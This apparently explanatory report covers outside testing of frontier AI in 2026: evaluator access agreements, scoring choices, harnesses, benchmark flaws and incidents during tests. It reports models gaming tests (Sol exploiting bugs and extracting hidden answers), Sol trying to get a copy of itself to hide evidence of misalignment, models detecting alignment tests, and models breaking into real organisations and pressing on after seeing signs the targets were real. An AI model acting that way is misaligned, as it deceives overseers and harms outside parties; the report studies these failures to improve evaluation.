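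The rule works badly when an employee reveals something that OpenAI would rather not disclose. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week. OpenAI declines to attest to it, so Apollo asks for the logs. The agreement allows OpenAI to withhold information on grounds of security risk, technical infeasibility or intellectual property protection. If OpenAI withholds the logs too, Apollo can report that the company refused an attestation, but it can't publish what the engineer said. Readers would be unable to tell whether the missing information was trivial.

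Apollo could make such refusals more informative by publishing how many attestations it requested, how many OpenAI gave, and which of the four claims each refusal affected. Readers could then distinguish an isolated refusal, such as one out of 40, from a worrying pattern, such as ten refusals about the same claim.

Apollo must also involve OpenAI before it has a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. An employee with a serious complaint may well decide not to make it under those conditions. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

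### Altman's September promise

On 12 September, after Anthropic promised to bring in evaluators with employee-level access, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Many AI safety researchers consider the November agreements a retreat.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four assessors really seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. She thinks interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that in many cases the company can approve the members of the assessment teams and choose which employees they speak to. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four assessors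 has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

OpenAI replies that embedded evaluations have no standards yet. It expects to deepen these relationships and share what it learns. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, says the assessors get deep access to the tools and models "most important for assessing key, relevant and timely safety claims".

The critics are right about the promise. Someone who can speak freely only to approved staff and can't read the company's messages does not have employee-like access, and OpenAI concedes this with its own phrase, "some of the same internal resources". The lack of a standard doesn't excuse this, because Altman chose the words himself, and a month earlier Anthropic had announced something closer to what he promised.

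The assessments could still be good despite their narrow scope. Apollo can test whether a model hides its reasoning without reading every Slack channel, and a narrow question and enough time can lead to a better answer than unrestricted access. OpenAI has also brought in four organisations with different skills, as the AI Evaluator Forum recommended in its letter, while Anthropic's October announcement covered only METR. Mowshowitz and Nathan Calvin both criticise the narrow scope but see value in the agreements as a first step, and Mowshowitz calls the four organisations good choices.

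The narrow scopes do more harm to the search for problems nobody has anticipated. METR wrote in October that independent researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of "an employee studying similar questions". An evaluator with that access can trace an odd result through other training runs, but one whose agreement covers a single run has to ask permission first.

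### The dismissed employees

OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers that autumn made the argument over access more bitter. According to Mowshowitz, all three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators. OpenAI justified the dismissals by citing its rules on sensitive information. Korbak and Mikita Balesni link their dismissal to how they communicated with evaluators, and both publicly criticised the November agreements.

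Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access and scope. Altman had already promised employee-like access, so Balesni asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" Korbak called the promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw from the inside how it dealt with evaluators. The November terms fit their description of the negotiations.

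Their account of why they lost their jobs is harder to assess, because OpenAI disputes it and the messages that would settle the question aren't public. AI companies have reason to worry about leaks. Reuters reported in October that they fear evaluators working inside could carry secrets to rivals. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of an access key for public models, though it believes nobody reached sensitive information. A well-meaning employee could breach a reasonable rule by giving an evaluator more than the agreement allows.

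But even if the dismissals were entirely justified, they will probably make outside assessments at OpenAI less informative. Employees who talk to Apollo now know that three colleagues who worked with outside investigators lost their jobs in a dispute over sharing information. A cautious employee would answer only the questions asked. OpenAI could reduce employees' fear of speaking by giving them and the assessors the same written list of permitted topics, and by promising not to punish anyone who keeps to it.

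## How much an AI test result depends on the evaluator's method

An evaluator with full access and no stake in the result still has to decide what counts as a success, which software to run the model in, and how long to let it try. In 2026, one such decision changed a headline result by a factor of more than 20, even though the model and its answers stayed the same.

### Three ways to score a cheat

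METR describes a model's ability by its "time horizon", the length of software task that the model completes 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. METR runs the model on tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its success rate, which falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

This worked badly for GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR (2026) evaluated in June, because Sol often cheated by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task prohibited. In one task, its interim submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by Sol more often than by any public model it had run with the same software. The estimate of Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated the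 cheating attempts.

| Treatment of a cheat | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | none given |

A hypothetical example shows how much the rule for counting cheating matters. Suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves eight honestly, cheats on six and fails the other six. If cheats count as failures, its success rate is 40%, so its horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If they count as successes, the rate is 70% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. Discarding them leaves eight successes out of 14, or 57%, which also puts the horizon above 16 hours.

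For Sol, discarding the attempts that involved cheating left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, so the curve was poorly constrained. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

Each rule suits a different question. Counting cheats as failures measures how well the model does the work as asked, which is what a customer wants to know. But a model that cheated might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so this rule can understate its ability. Counting cheats as successes measures how good the model is at getting past the scorer. Discarding cheats may leave mostly tasks the model found easy enough to do honestly. When evaluators want to know how dangerous a model could be, METR's standard rule can make it look safer than it is. Closing the loopholes and rerunning the tasks where the model cheated would give a better answer.

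METR published all three figures and said none was a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. That conclusion relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared, so it depended more on OpenAI than a reader of the headline number might assume.

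METR also disclosed that, under a non-disclosure agreement, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve its post. METR said it had changed no conclusions because of the review, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. It warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

Cheating had less effect on the result for an earlier model, GPT-5.4. METR first estimated its time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 after human reviewers removed the successes that came from cheating, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). If models keep cheating more, measured time horizons will increasingly depend on how evaluators score cheating.

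### Two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3

A harness is the software that gives a model its instructions, tools and memory during a test. The choice of harness had an unusually large effect on scores in ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple but unfamiliar games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. The score compares how efficiently a model and people play. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, made both measurements itself.

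The two harnesses differ mainly in what information the model retains. In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved Astra's private reasoning between requests and used "compaction", which condenses a long conversation so that the model can keep using earlier information.

OpenAI had complained about the benchmark's official harness two months before Astra's release. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness threw away the private reasoning of the model, Sol, after every move. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and turned on compaction,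 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize then found a large effect of the kind the company had described when it ran its own tests of Astra, at every level of reasoning effort. This supports the company's explanation, which deserved some suspicion because the company was accounting for its own low score.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
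|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two headline figures come from different rows. The fairest comparison is at maximum effort, where the harness made a difference of 36 percentage points. Astra did better with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness, and the adapter runs were cheaper.

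Many news stories compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, including one by TNW, which later corrected the impression in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, but Astra's did not. In the Standard harness, Astra scored about 55 points higher than Sol. The other 37 points of the apparent jump came from changing the harness and the effort setting.

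ARC Prize defends the Standard harness because it gives every developer's model the same minimal interface, and it believes a truly general AI should be able to solve the games under those conditions. OpenAI prefers the settings it uses in its own products. A shared harness is better for ranking models, although it may still favour models that depend less on their earlier reasoning. An evaluator needs the stronger harness to find out what a capable user could get a model to do. Astra's score of 62.7%, for example, was far below the limit of what it could do.

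ARC Prize now intends to publish both scores and label them. It acknowledges that the benchmark is narrow and does not claim that the higher score shows Astra is a general intelligence.

Results can also depend on how much computing the evaluator allows. OpenAI reports that when UK AISI raised a model's budget on a simulated cyberattack from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59%. It was still rising at the largest budget, so the score is a lower bound on the model's ability. OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of one success, since a low success rate can understate the risk. If an attack works only 5% of the time but each attempt costs $20, a patient attacker will pay about $400 per success on average.

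### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

METR and ARC Prize disclosed the figures that pulled against each other. On Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of AI models, a developer could keep the less flattering ones private. Visitors to the site enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from the results of pairwise contests. On the scale the site uses, and ignoring ties, the chance that model A beats model B is

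1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400)).

A lead of 100 points therefore means winning about 64% of the time, while a lead of 17 points means winning about 52%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some developers privately tested many versions of a model and let the Arena publish only the rating of the one they released. The researchers identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it launched its Llama 4 models, ten from Google, and none from academic laboratories.

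To show what a developer could gain from multiple entries, researchers entered two identical copies of one of their own models in the Arena without telling its operators. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

Arena, which runs the site, replied that the ratings of the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals. That is true, and a 17-point gap is ordinary noise for ratings with margins of error of about 21 points either way. But a developer benefits from that noise if it can publish the higher rating.

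The two sides disagree more seriously about the size of that benefit. Singh and colleagues put it at about 100 points for ten private versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Both figures come from a simulation, and Arena objects that they reflect an arbitrary assumption about how much the versions differ. Arena estimates the benefit at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

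The best-of-three calculation for cannabis gives a rough independent check here. If the 21-point margins are 95% intervals, one standard deviation is about 11 points. The highest-scoring of 27 equally good versions would then score about two standard deviations, or 22 points, above its true rating by luck alone. That is enough to overtake several rivals but well short of 100 points.

Arena says this gain disappears as new visitors vote on the released model. That is true if the gain came from luck alone, but not if the developer has chosen a version that is really better at pleasing Arena voters. Arena considers this a benefit, since a benchmark should help developers find their best model. But a version that wins votes on the site may not be the best one for other work, and rivals who tested only once had less chance to find one that would win votes.

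The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed that Arena's first public reply did not address selective release. Arena had stressed that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases, which lets the company hide the scores of its other models.

Singh and colleagues have a stake in this argument, because eight of the 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research laboratory, and Cohere competes on the leaderboard. They disclosed this, and said they began the study because the site seemed to be showing their model to fewer visitors. Arena denies favouring anyone. It says that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that every developer could enter private versions, and that Cohere had tested two to three times as many private versions as xAI or OpenAI in early 2025.

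One of the disputed numbers depends on how "open" is defined. Singh and colleagues reported that fully open-source models had 8.9% of the site's data, and Arena countered that open models had 40.9%. The study had a separate category, with 29.7%, for models whose developers let anyone download the weights but keep other parts private. The two categories total 38.6%, close to Arena's figure.

Singh and colleagues want Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each developer to, for example, three private versions at a time. Arena promised that if a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, it would mark the rating "provisional" until it had 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes help correct for a version that was chosen because it scored well by luck, but readers would still not know how many versions the developer had tried or how the rejected ones had scored. The economists'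 proposal to publish every credit rating would reveal the equivalent information about credit ratings.

### Coding tests that fail correct answers

A wrong score may also come from a faulty question. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A model is given a description of a bug and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. OpenAI built this version in 2024 by having software engineers remove bad problems from an older set.

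The engineers who screened the benchmark missed many faulty problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI re-examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and OpenAI judged that 59.4% had serious faults. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required the fix to be written in a particular way. One required a function name that the problem never mentioned, so a correct fix that used another name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

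These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set, so a model that had never seen the answers would struggle to score much above 84%. The best published score was 80.9%. OpenAI also found that its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. A higher score might therefore show only that a model had seen more of the test during training.

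OpenAI looked only at problems that its model tended to fail. This works well for finding tests that are too strict, but poorly for finding ones that are too lax, because a model passes those. A developer also has an interest in finding that its model failed because the tests were flawed. But the examples are easy to check, and OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had helped to create.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks and two groups then reviewed them. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, while human engineers found 249. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The true share may be higher, because nobody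 reviewed the other 445 tasks in the same depth.

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed every sound task would score only 70%, so at least ten points of the top score must have come from broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Copying may also have raised the score. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models took solutions from the projects' histories.

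### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a chemical sample, an AI model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. A model that behaves well because it detects signs of a test will produce the same result as one that always behaves well.

Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by giving the model reason to think that high scores might cause its developer to remove an ability or block its release. According to OpenAI, the model still scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third task, so it apparently did not try to look weak. But in 52% of the samples with this incentive, Apollo found at least moderate signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected an alignment test. It found none in the comparison samples without the incentive.

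The high scores are good evidence that GPT-5.5 could answer the questions, but much weaker evidence that it would be honest when it didn't suspect a test. Readers can see this difference only because OpenAI let Apollo read the model's reasoning. OpenAI has given Apollo and METR this kind of access since GPT-5.

METR also noticed Sol reasoning about its test environment. In some of the incidents that OpenAI shared with METR, the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment. METR found it partly reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such obvious misbehaviour, because this suggested that the company would also notice something worse. If a future model showed much less misbehaviour, METR would worry that it had learned to avoid detection.

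This reasoning is sensible, but it makes both good and bad behaviour hard to interpret. Only a separate check of the company's monitoring can settle which explanation is right, and METR says an ordinary pre-release test can't provide that check. The summer tests of OpenAI's monitoring system were an attempt at one.

### How much a clean result proves

If an evaluator finds a dangerous ability after two days with limited access, the finding still counts. If it finds nothing, the value of the result depends on how likely the test was to reveal the ability if the model had it. Suppose experts estimate, before the test, a 20% chance that a model has some dangerous ability, and the test never raises a false alarm.

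| Chance that the test reveals the ability if the model has it | Chance that the model has it after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |

A clean result from the weakest test hardly changes anyone's opinion. Valisure's lower-temperature test for NDMA had this problem because it could not detect amounts below the daily limit.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) explains how restrictions on evaluators' access weaken AI tests. Evaluators who can use only the product on sale have to contend with its safety filters, and limits on requests may leave them with too little data. With too little time, they can't design new tests, fix faulty ones or repeat surprising results. Apollo and UK AISI each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

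A test result depends on the evaluator's effort as well as their access. UK AISI's experts found a single attack pattern that bypassed GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards on every malicious request OpenAI had supplied. They then built a harness that applied the attack automatically over long tasks. An evaluator who had typed in a few forbidden questions and received refusals could have truthfully reported that the safeguards held.

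Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, which combine access to the model with information about it.

- AL1 is "black-box" access with minimal information. The evaluator can send requests and read the answers, sometimes along with the model's reasoning. It might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model.
- AL2 is "grey-box" access with substantial information. The evaluator can also see some of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. This level is for models with significantly greater abilities.
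- AL3 is "white-box" access with comprehensive information. The evaluator can examine the model's internal activity in full and retrain it. Charnock and colleagues would use this level when abilities have jumped or the decision to release depends on the evaluation.

They match these access levels to three phrases in the EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI, which asks for "appropriate" access without defining the term. They read the code's "best practice" as AL1, the lowest level. On that reading, a developer could claim to follow best practice while giving evaluators too little access to find a serious problem.

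Developers have valid security reasons to limit access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after an evaluation ends. Hurel and colleagues wrote it for RUSI, a British defence and security institute, with support from Google. They want developers and evaluators to agree on a set of access levels, with security measures to match each risk. Charnock and colleagues also acknowledge the risks but think supervised access, activity logs and other measures used in other industries can mostly control them.

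### Which safeguard catches which failure

No single precaution would have prevented all of these problems. Most of them have a fairly specific remedy.

| Safeguard | Failure it would catch | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test plan fixed in advance | choosing a scoring rule, setting or model version after seeing the results | private versions on Chatbot Arena |
| Validation on known cases | tests that reject right answers or accept wrong ones | SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro |
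| Results under several scoring rules and harnesses | a headline that depends on one choice | Sol's time horizon and Astra's game scores |
| Retained logs | cheating, refusals and signs that the model suspected a test | Sol and GPT-5.5 |
| Replication by a second evaluator | coding mistakes, lucky runs and artefacts of one method | NDMA that formed in Valisure's oven |
| Sufficient time and access | abilities that the first attempt failed to bring out | UK AISI's larger computing budget |
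| A list of untested questions | readers who treat a narrow result as a general one | METR's focus on Sol's abilities rather than its alignment |

A fixed plan exposes dishonest evaluators and protects honest ones from unfair accusations. METR had a standard rule for cheating before it tested Sol, so nobody can reasonably accuse it of picking 11.3 hours to make the model look less capable. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask developers to state which results would prove their conclusions wrong and whether they wrote this down in advance. But AI models do things nobody planned for, and Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust their methods and scope when problems emerge. An evaluator can combine a fixed plan with this freedom by keeping the original plan and publishing a dated list of changes.

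Validation on known cases means running a test on cases where the evaluator already knows the correct result. Singh and colleagues did this when they entered two identical models, which should have received the same rating. The builders of a coding benchmark could run its hidden tests on several correct fixes by different programmers and on some deliberately incomplete ones. An evaluator looking for sandbagging could include a model it has instructed to underperform. If the test misses that model, its failure to detect sandbagging in other models is weak evidence that they aren't sandbagging.

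Logs are only useful if they contain enough detail and someone reads them. A final score alone would have counted Sol's cheats as successes. Evaluators also need the model's raw reasoning, and developers have to avoid training models to make that reasoning look good. METR counts OpenAI's restraint in such training among the company's better practices.

Replication is expensive, so the Frontier Model Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, important to safety or close to a danger threshold. It notes that the second evaluator needs nearly the same model and a full description of the original test, including the exact prompts, and that even then answers vary from run to run. A second evaluator provides a stronger check by using a different method, as the FDA did with ranitidine.

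The easiest safeguards are listing the questions that were not tested and reporting the results under other scoring rules. Evaluators often already have the data to apply other scoring rules. METR, for example, calculated its three figures for Sol without new test runs.

### Who wrote the standards, and where they disagree

Six documents from 2025 and 2026 set out how outsiders should test frontier AI systems or report the results. They cover different parts of the work, so an evaluation could satisfy one and fail another.

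| Document | Written by | Main subject | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM, 2025 | researchers at METR, SecureBio, GovAI and Stanford, and one independent | what a published report should contain | whether the test itself was good |
| Frontier Model Forum report, August 2025 | the developers' industry body | what outside assessments are for | how much access is enough |
| AEF-1, December 2025 | the AI Evaluator Forum | minimum conditions for an evaluation | which kinds of access are sufficient |
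| AI Assurance Levels, January 2026 | a large group led by the auditing institute AVERI | how much confidence an audit supports | how to carry out the top two levels |
| Access levels AL1 to AL3, January 2026 | researchers at policy groups and MIT | access to the model, information and time | how the levels should change as practice improves |
| OpenAI's playbook, May 2026 | a developer | the claim, the harness and checks for distorted results | how to test for misalignment |

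STREAM has the most detailed guidance on reporting. It covers tests with set questions about chemical and biological weapons, though McCaslin and colleagues think much of it would suit other subjects. Under STREAM, a report should give an example question, the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the number of runs, the uncertainty, results under alternative conditions, and any notable disagreement about what the results mean. If publishing a detail would help someone build a weapon, the developer should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement. Following STREAM would expose many weak tests, since readers could see what was missing, but a developer could follow it fully and still report a test that measures the wrong thing.

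AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access" for the characteristic under evaluation. Charnock and colleagues object that it doesn't explain concretely when an evaluator needs each kind of access. Their three access levels would help fill that gap. An evaluator could complete the AEF-1 checklist and add that it had AL1 access for six days, which would give readers much more information than the word "sufficient".

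The AI Assurance Levels grade how much confidence an audit can support. Brundage and colleagues call AAL-1 the peak of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can mainly judge one system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It requires auditors to use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, but at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them stop being true, for example after a model changes.

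Deep access to a model doesn't guarantee a high assurance level. A company could let auditors examine every part of a model, but choose the model itself and supply all the information about how the company uses it. The auditors would have AL3 access to the model, but their conclusions would still depend on trusting the company.

The sharpest disagreement is over how much outsiders should see. The Frontier Model Forum wants assessors to get "only the minimum information necessary", and expects developers to decide when to bring them in and how deeply. Brundage and colleues want deep access to models, training records and staff, in proportion to the confidence an audit is meant to give. Both positions match the interests of the people who hold them fairly closely. Developers want to protect their secrets, and several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that would carry out the audits.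 But a clean result is weaker evidence when the evaluator had less chance of finding a problem, so anyone who plans to rely on one has reason to favour more access. An outsider who sees only the minimum also can't easily tell whether the developer has set that minimum too low.

Definitions of white-box access vary. Hurel and colleagues include training data and development documents, while Charnock and colleagues treat that information separately. A developer could give evaluators white-box access under one definition but not the other, so a report should list what the evaluators could use.

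OpenAI and ARC Prize differ over who should choose the harness. In its May playbook, OpenAI asks outside evaluators to run at least one test of its models in Codex, its own coding agent, and offers guidance on getting the best performance. It accepts a shared harness for comparing models if it gives every model a reasonable chance to perform well. In its July post on ARC-AGI-3, however, OpenAI recommends its preferred settings even for comparisons. The company benefits commercially when evaluators use its software and its models score well. Still, a developer's guidance usually raises measured ability, which makes a danger harder to miss. When testing safeguards, evaluators risk trying only the methods the developer suggests, so they should treat its harness as a minimum and add their own attacks.

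The documents agree that readers need to know how an evaluator obtained a score. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests, because many of the same people wrote them. Chris Painter of METR and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford co-wrote both STREAM and the assurance levels. Stephen Casper and Aidan Homewood worked on both the access levels and the assurance levels, and Conrad Stosz worked on AEF-1 and the assurance levels. OpenAI provides stronger support because its interests differ from those of most of these authors. It also asks evaluators to report the harness, the budget, their checks for cheating and how any cheating affected the score.

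## AI safety tests that reached outside systems, and the legal response

Evaluators also have to keep a test from harming anyone outside it. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own test records. It found that its models had entered the systems of three real organisations while working in a test environment belonging to Irregular, a commercial evaluator. Meta has also found that its AI systems hacked into places they shouldn't have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

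### Six runs in Irregular's test environment

All three break-ins happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a piece of secret text on another machine in a fictional network. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure a model's hacking ability before release. It ran them without its usual misuse filters and monitoring but left the models' safety training in place.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Anthropic had told the models in the prompt that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online.

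| Model | Runs | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | took credentials and reached several hundred rows of a company's data | carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's systems | concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | 1 | compromised one company's application | stopped |

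In the first incident, Irregular had by bad luck given its fictional target the same name as a real company with a website. When Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, it attacked the real one.

Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were trying to do what it had asked. This explanation is also less embarrassing for a company that sells the models. It fits the research model fairly well but Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and none of the runs stopped for that reason. Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to were "short of ideal behavior".

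The newest of the three models behaved best, which gives Anthropic "cautious optimism". But the models faced different exercises, and one run of the newest model is very little evidence. All six runs are also hard to interpret because the prompt made a false statement about the network, and the models might have behaved differently if Anthropic had told them the truth. Anthropic could test this by repeating the exercises on a sealed copy of the internet, with an accurate prompt in half the runs.

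### Who set up the tests and who noticed

Anthropic wrote the prompt, and Irregular supplied the environment and chose the fictional target. It is less clear who left the machines connected to the internet. Anthropic blames "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" in one passage and a misconfiguration in another. A misunderstanding might have meant that Irregular intended the machines to be online while Anthropic assumed they were offline, whereas a misconfiguration would mean that someone meant to disconnect them and failed.

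Irregular wrote in a post on X that "addressing these risks will require closer cooperation across the AI ecosystem", according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. In that sentence, Irregular neither disputed Anthropic's account nor explained the open connection. Anthropic said at the time that Irregular was conducting its own investigation.

Anthropic also said it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a "blameless" review. Engineers use such reviews because people report mistakes more readily when they don't expect punishment. But a company whose data a model has copied may need to know which firm made the mistake before it can claim compensation.

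Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the incidents before the July review, although the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and stopped all its cyber evaluations that day. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July. On 27 July it notified Irregular and began contacting the victims, and on 30 July it told the public. The two organisations it had reached by then had not detected the break-ins themselves.

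Anthropic deserves credit for looking and for publishing its findings within a week. Its delay over the weekend is harder to defend, because one model had taken credentials, and a company told on Friday could have changed its passwords before Monday.

The logs had contained the evidence since April. Anthropic acknowledges that both firms could have read transcripts and network logs more thoroughly, checked every route to the internet beforehand and monitored the tests as they ran. It also suggests stating in the prompt which systems a model may attack. However, OpenAI's agents escaped a supposedly isolated environment by exploiting an unknown flaw, so even an evaluator who has checked every connection needs someone watching the test and able to stop it.

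### When testers must report their own accidents

If an engineer at Irregular had found the April break-in first, telling Anthropic would have exposed a fault in a service Anthropic was buying. Telling the victim would have invited a claim against both firms, and telling the public might have breached a confidentiality agreement. If the engineer had said nothing, the victim would probably never have found out. There is no evidence that anyone at Irregular faced this choice, but any paid evaluator would have much the same incentives.

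An evaluator's concern for its reputation normally gives it some reason to resist a paying client. After an accident, the same concern gives it a reason to keep quiet, which also benefits the client. If the incident becomes public, both firms have a reason to describe the cause vaguely, because a precise admission would help anyone who sued them.

A second evaluator that had no part in the test could examine the logs and report what went wrong. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing such a review with METR, which would see all the transcripts and get some access to the models. Anthropic would still choose its reviewer, but METR did not build the test environment and so would have no mistake of its own to hide.

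Existing reporting laws cover these accidents poorly. American data-breach laws generally require the organisation that holds the data to notify the people affected, which doesn't help if that organisation doesn't know about the breach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days. As enacted, the law counts a loss of control as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model's theft of data during a test could fall outside that definition, and in any case the developer, not the evaluator, has the duty to report.

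A contract could fill part of the gap by requiring whichever firm discovers a break-in to notify the victim within a day, and by allowing the evaluator to do so without the developer's consent. Aviation offers a model for reports to regulators. American pilots who report an accidental rule violation within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though crimes and accidents don't qualify. A similar scheme for AI tests could spare evaluators who report promptly from fines while leaving victims free to claim compensation.

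### California's suit against OpenAI

On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and counterparts in other states wrote to OpenAI that it had failed to confirm that its "secure and isolated testing environment" was secure or isolated. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* wrongly describes the model as "released", when OpenAI was still testing it. The difference matters because a company may test a model without the protections it would keep in a product, and rules that apply only at release would not cover this danger.

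California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, but missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack that agents had already escaped. OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later, from Hugging Face. The state also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

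One legal claim is that OpenAI, partly by misleading people about its safeguards, violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that its testing is a public nuisance, an activity that interferes with the rights of a whole community. People more often associate public nuisance with pollution. No court has ruled on either claim.

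International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 incidents are cases OpenAI reported, not 80 separately confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have done no damage. The company has given the public little information about them, and the state says OpenAI answered subpoenas with blog posts, public material and a few dozen redacted communications.

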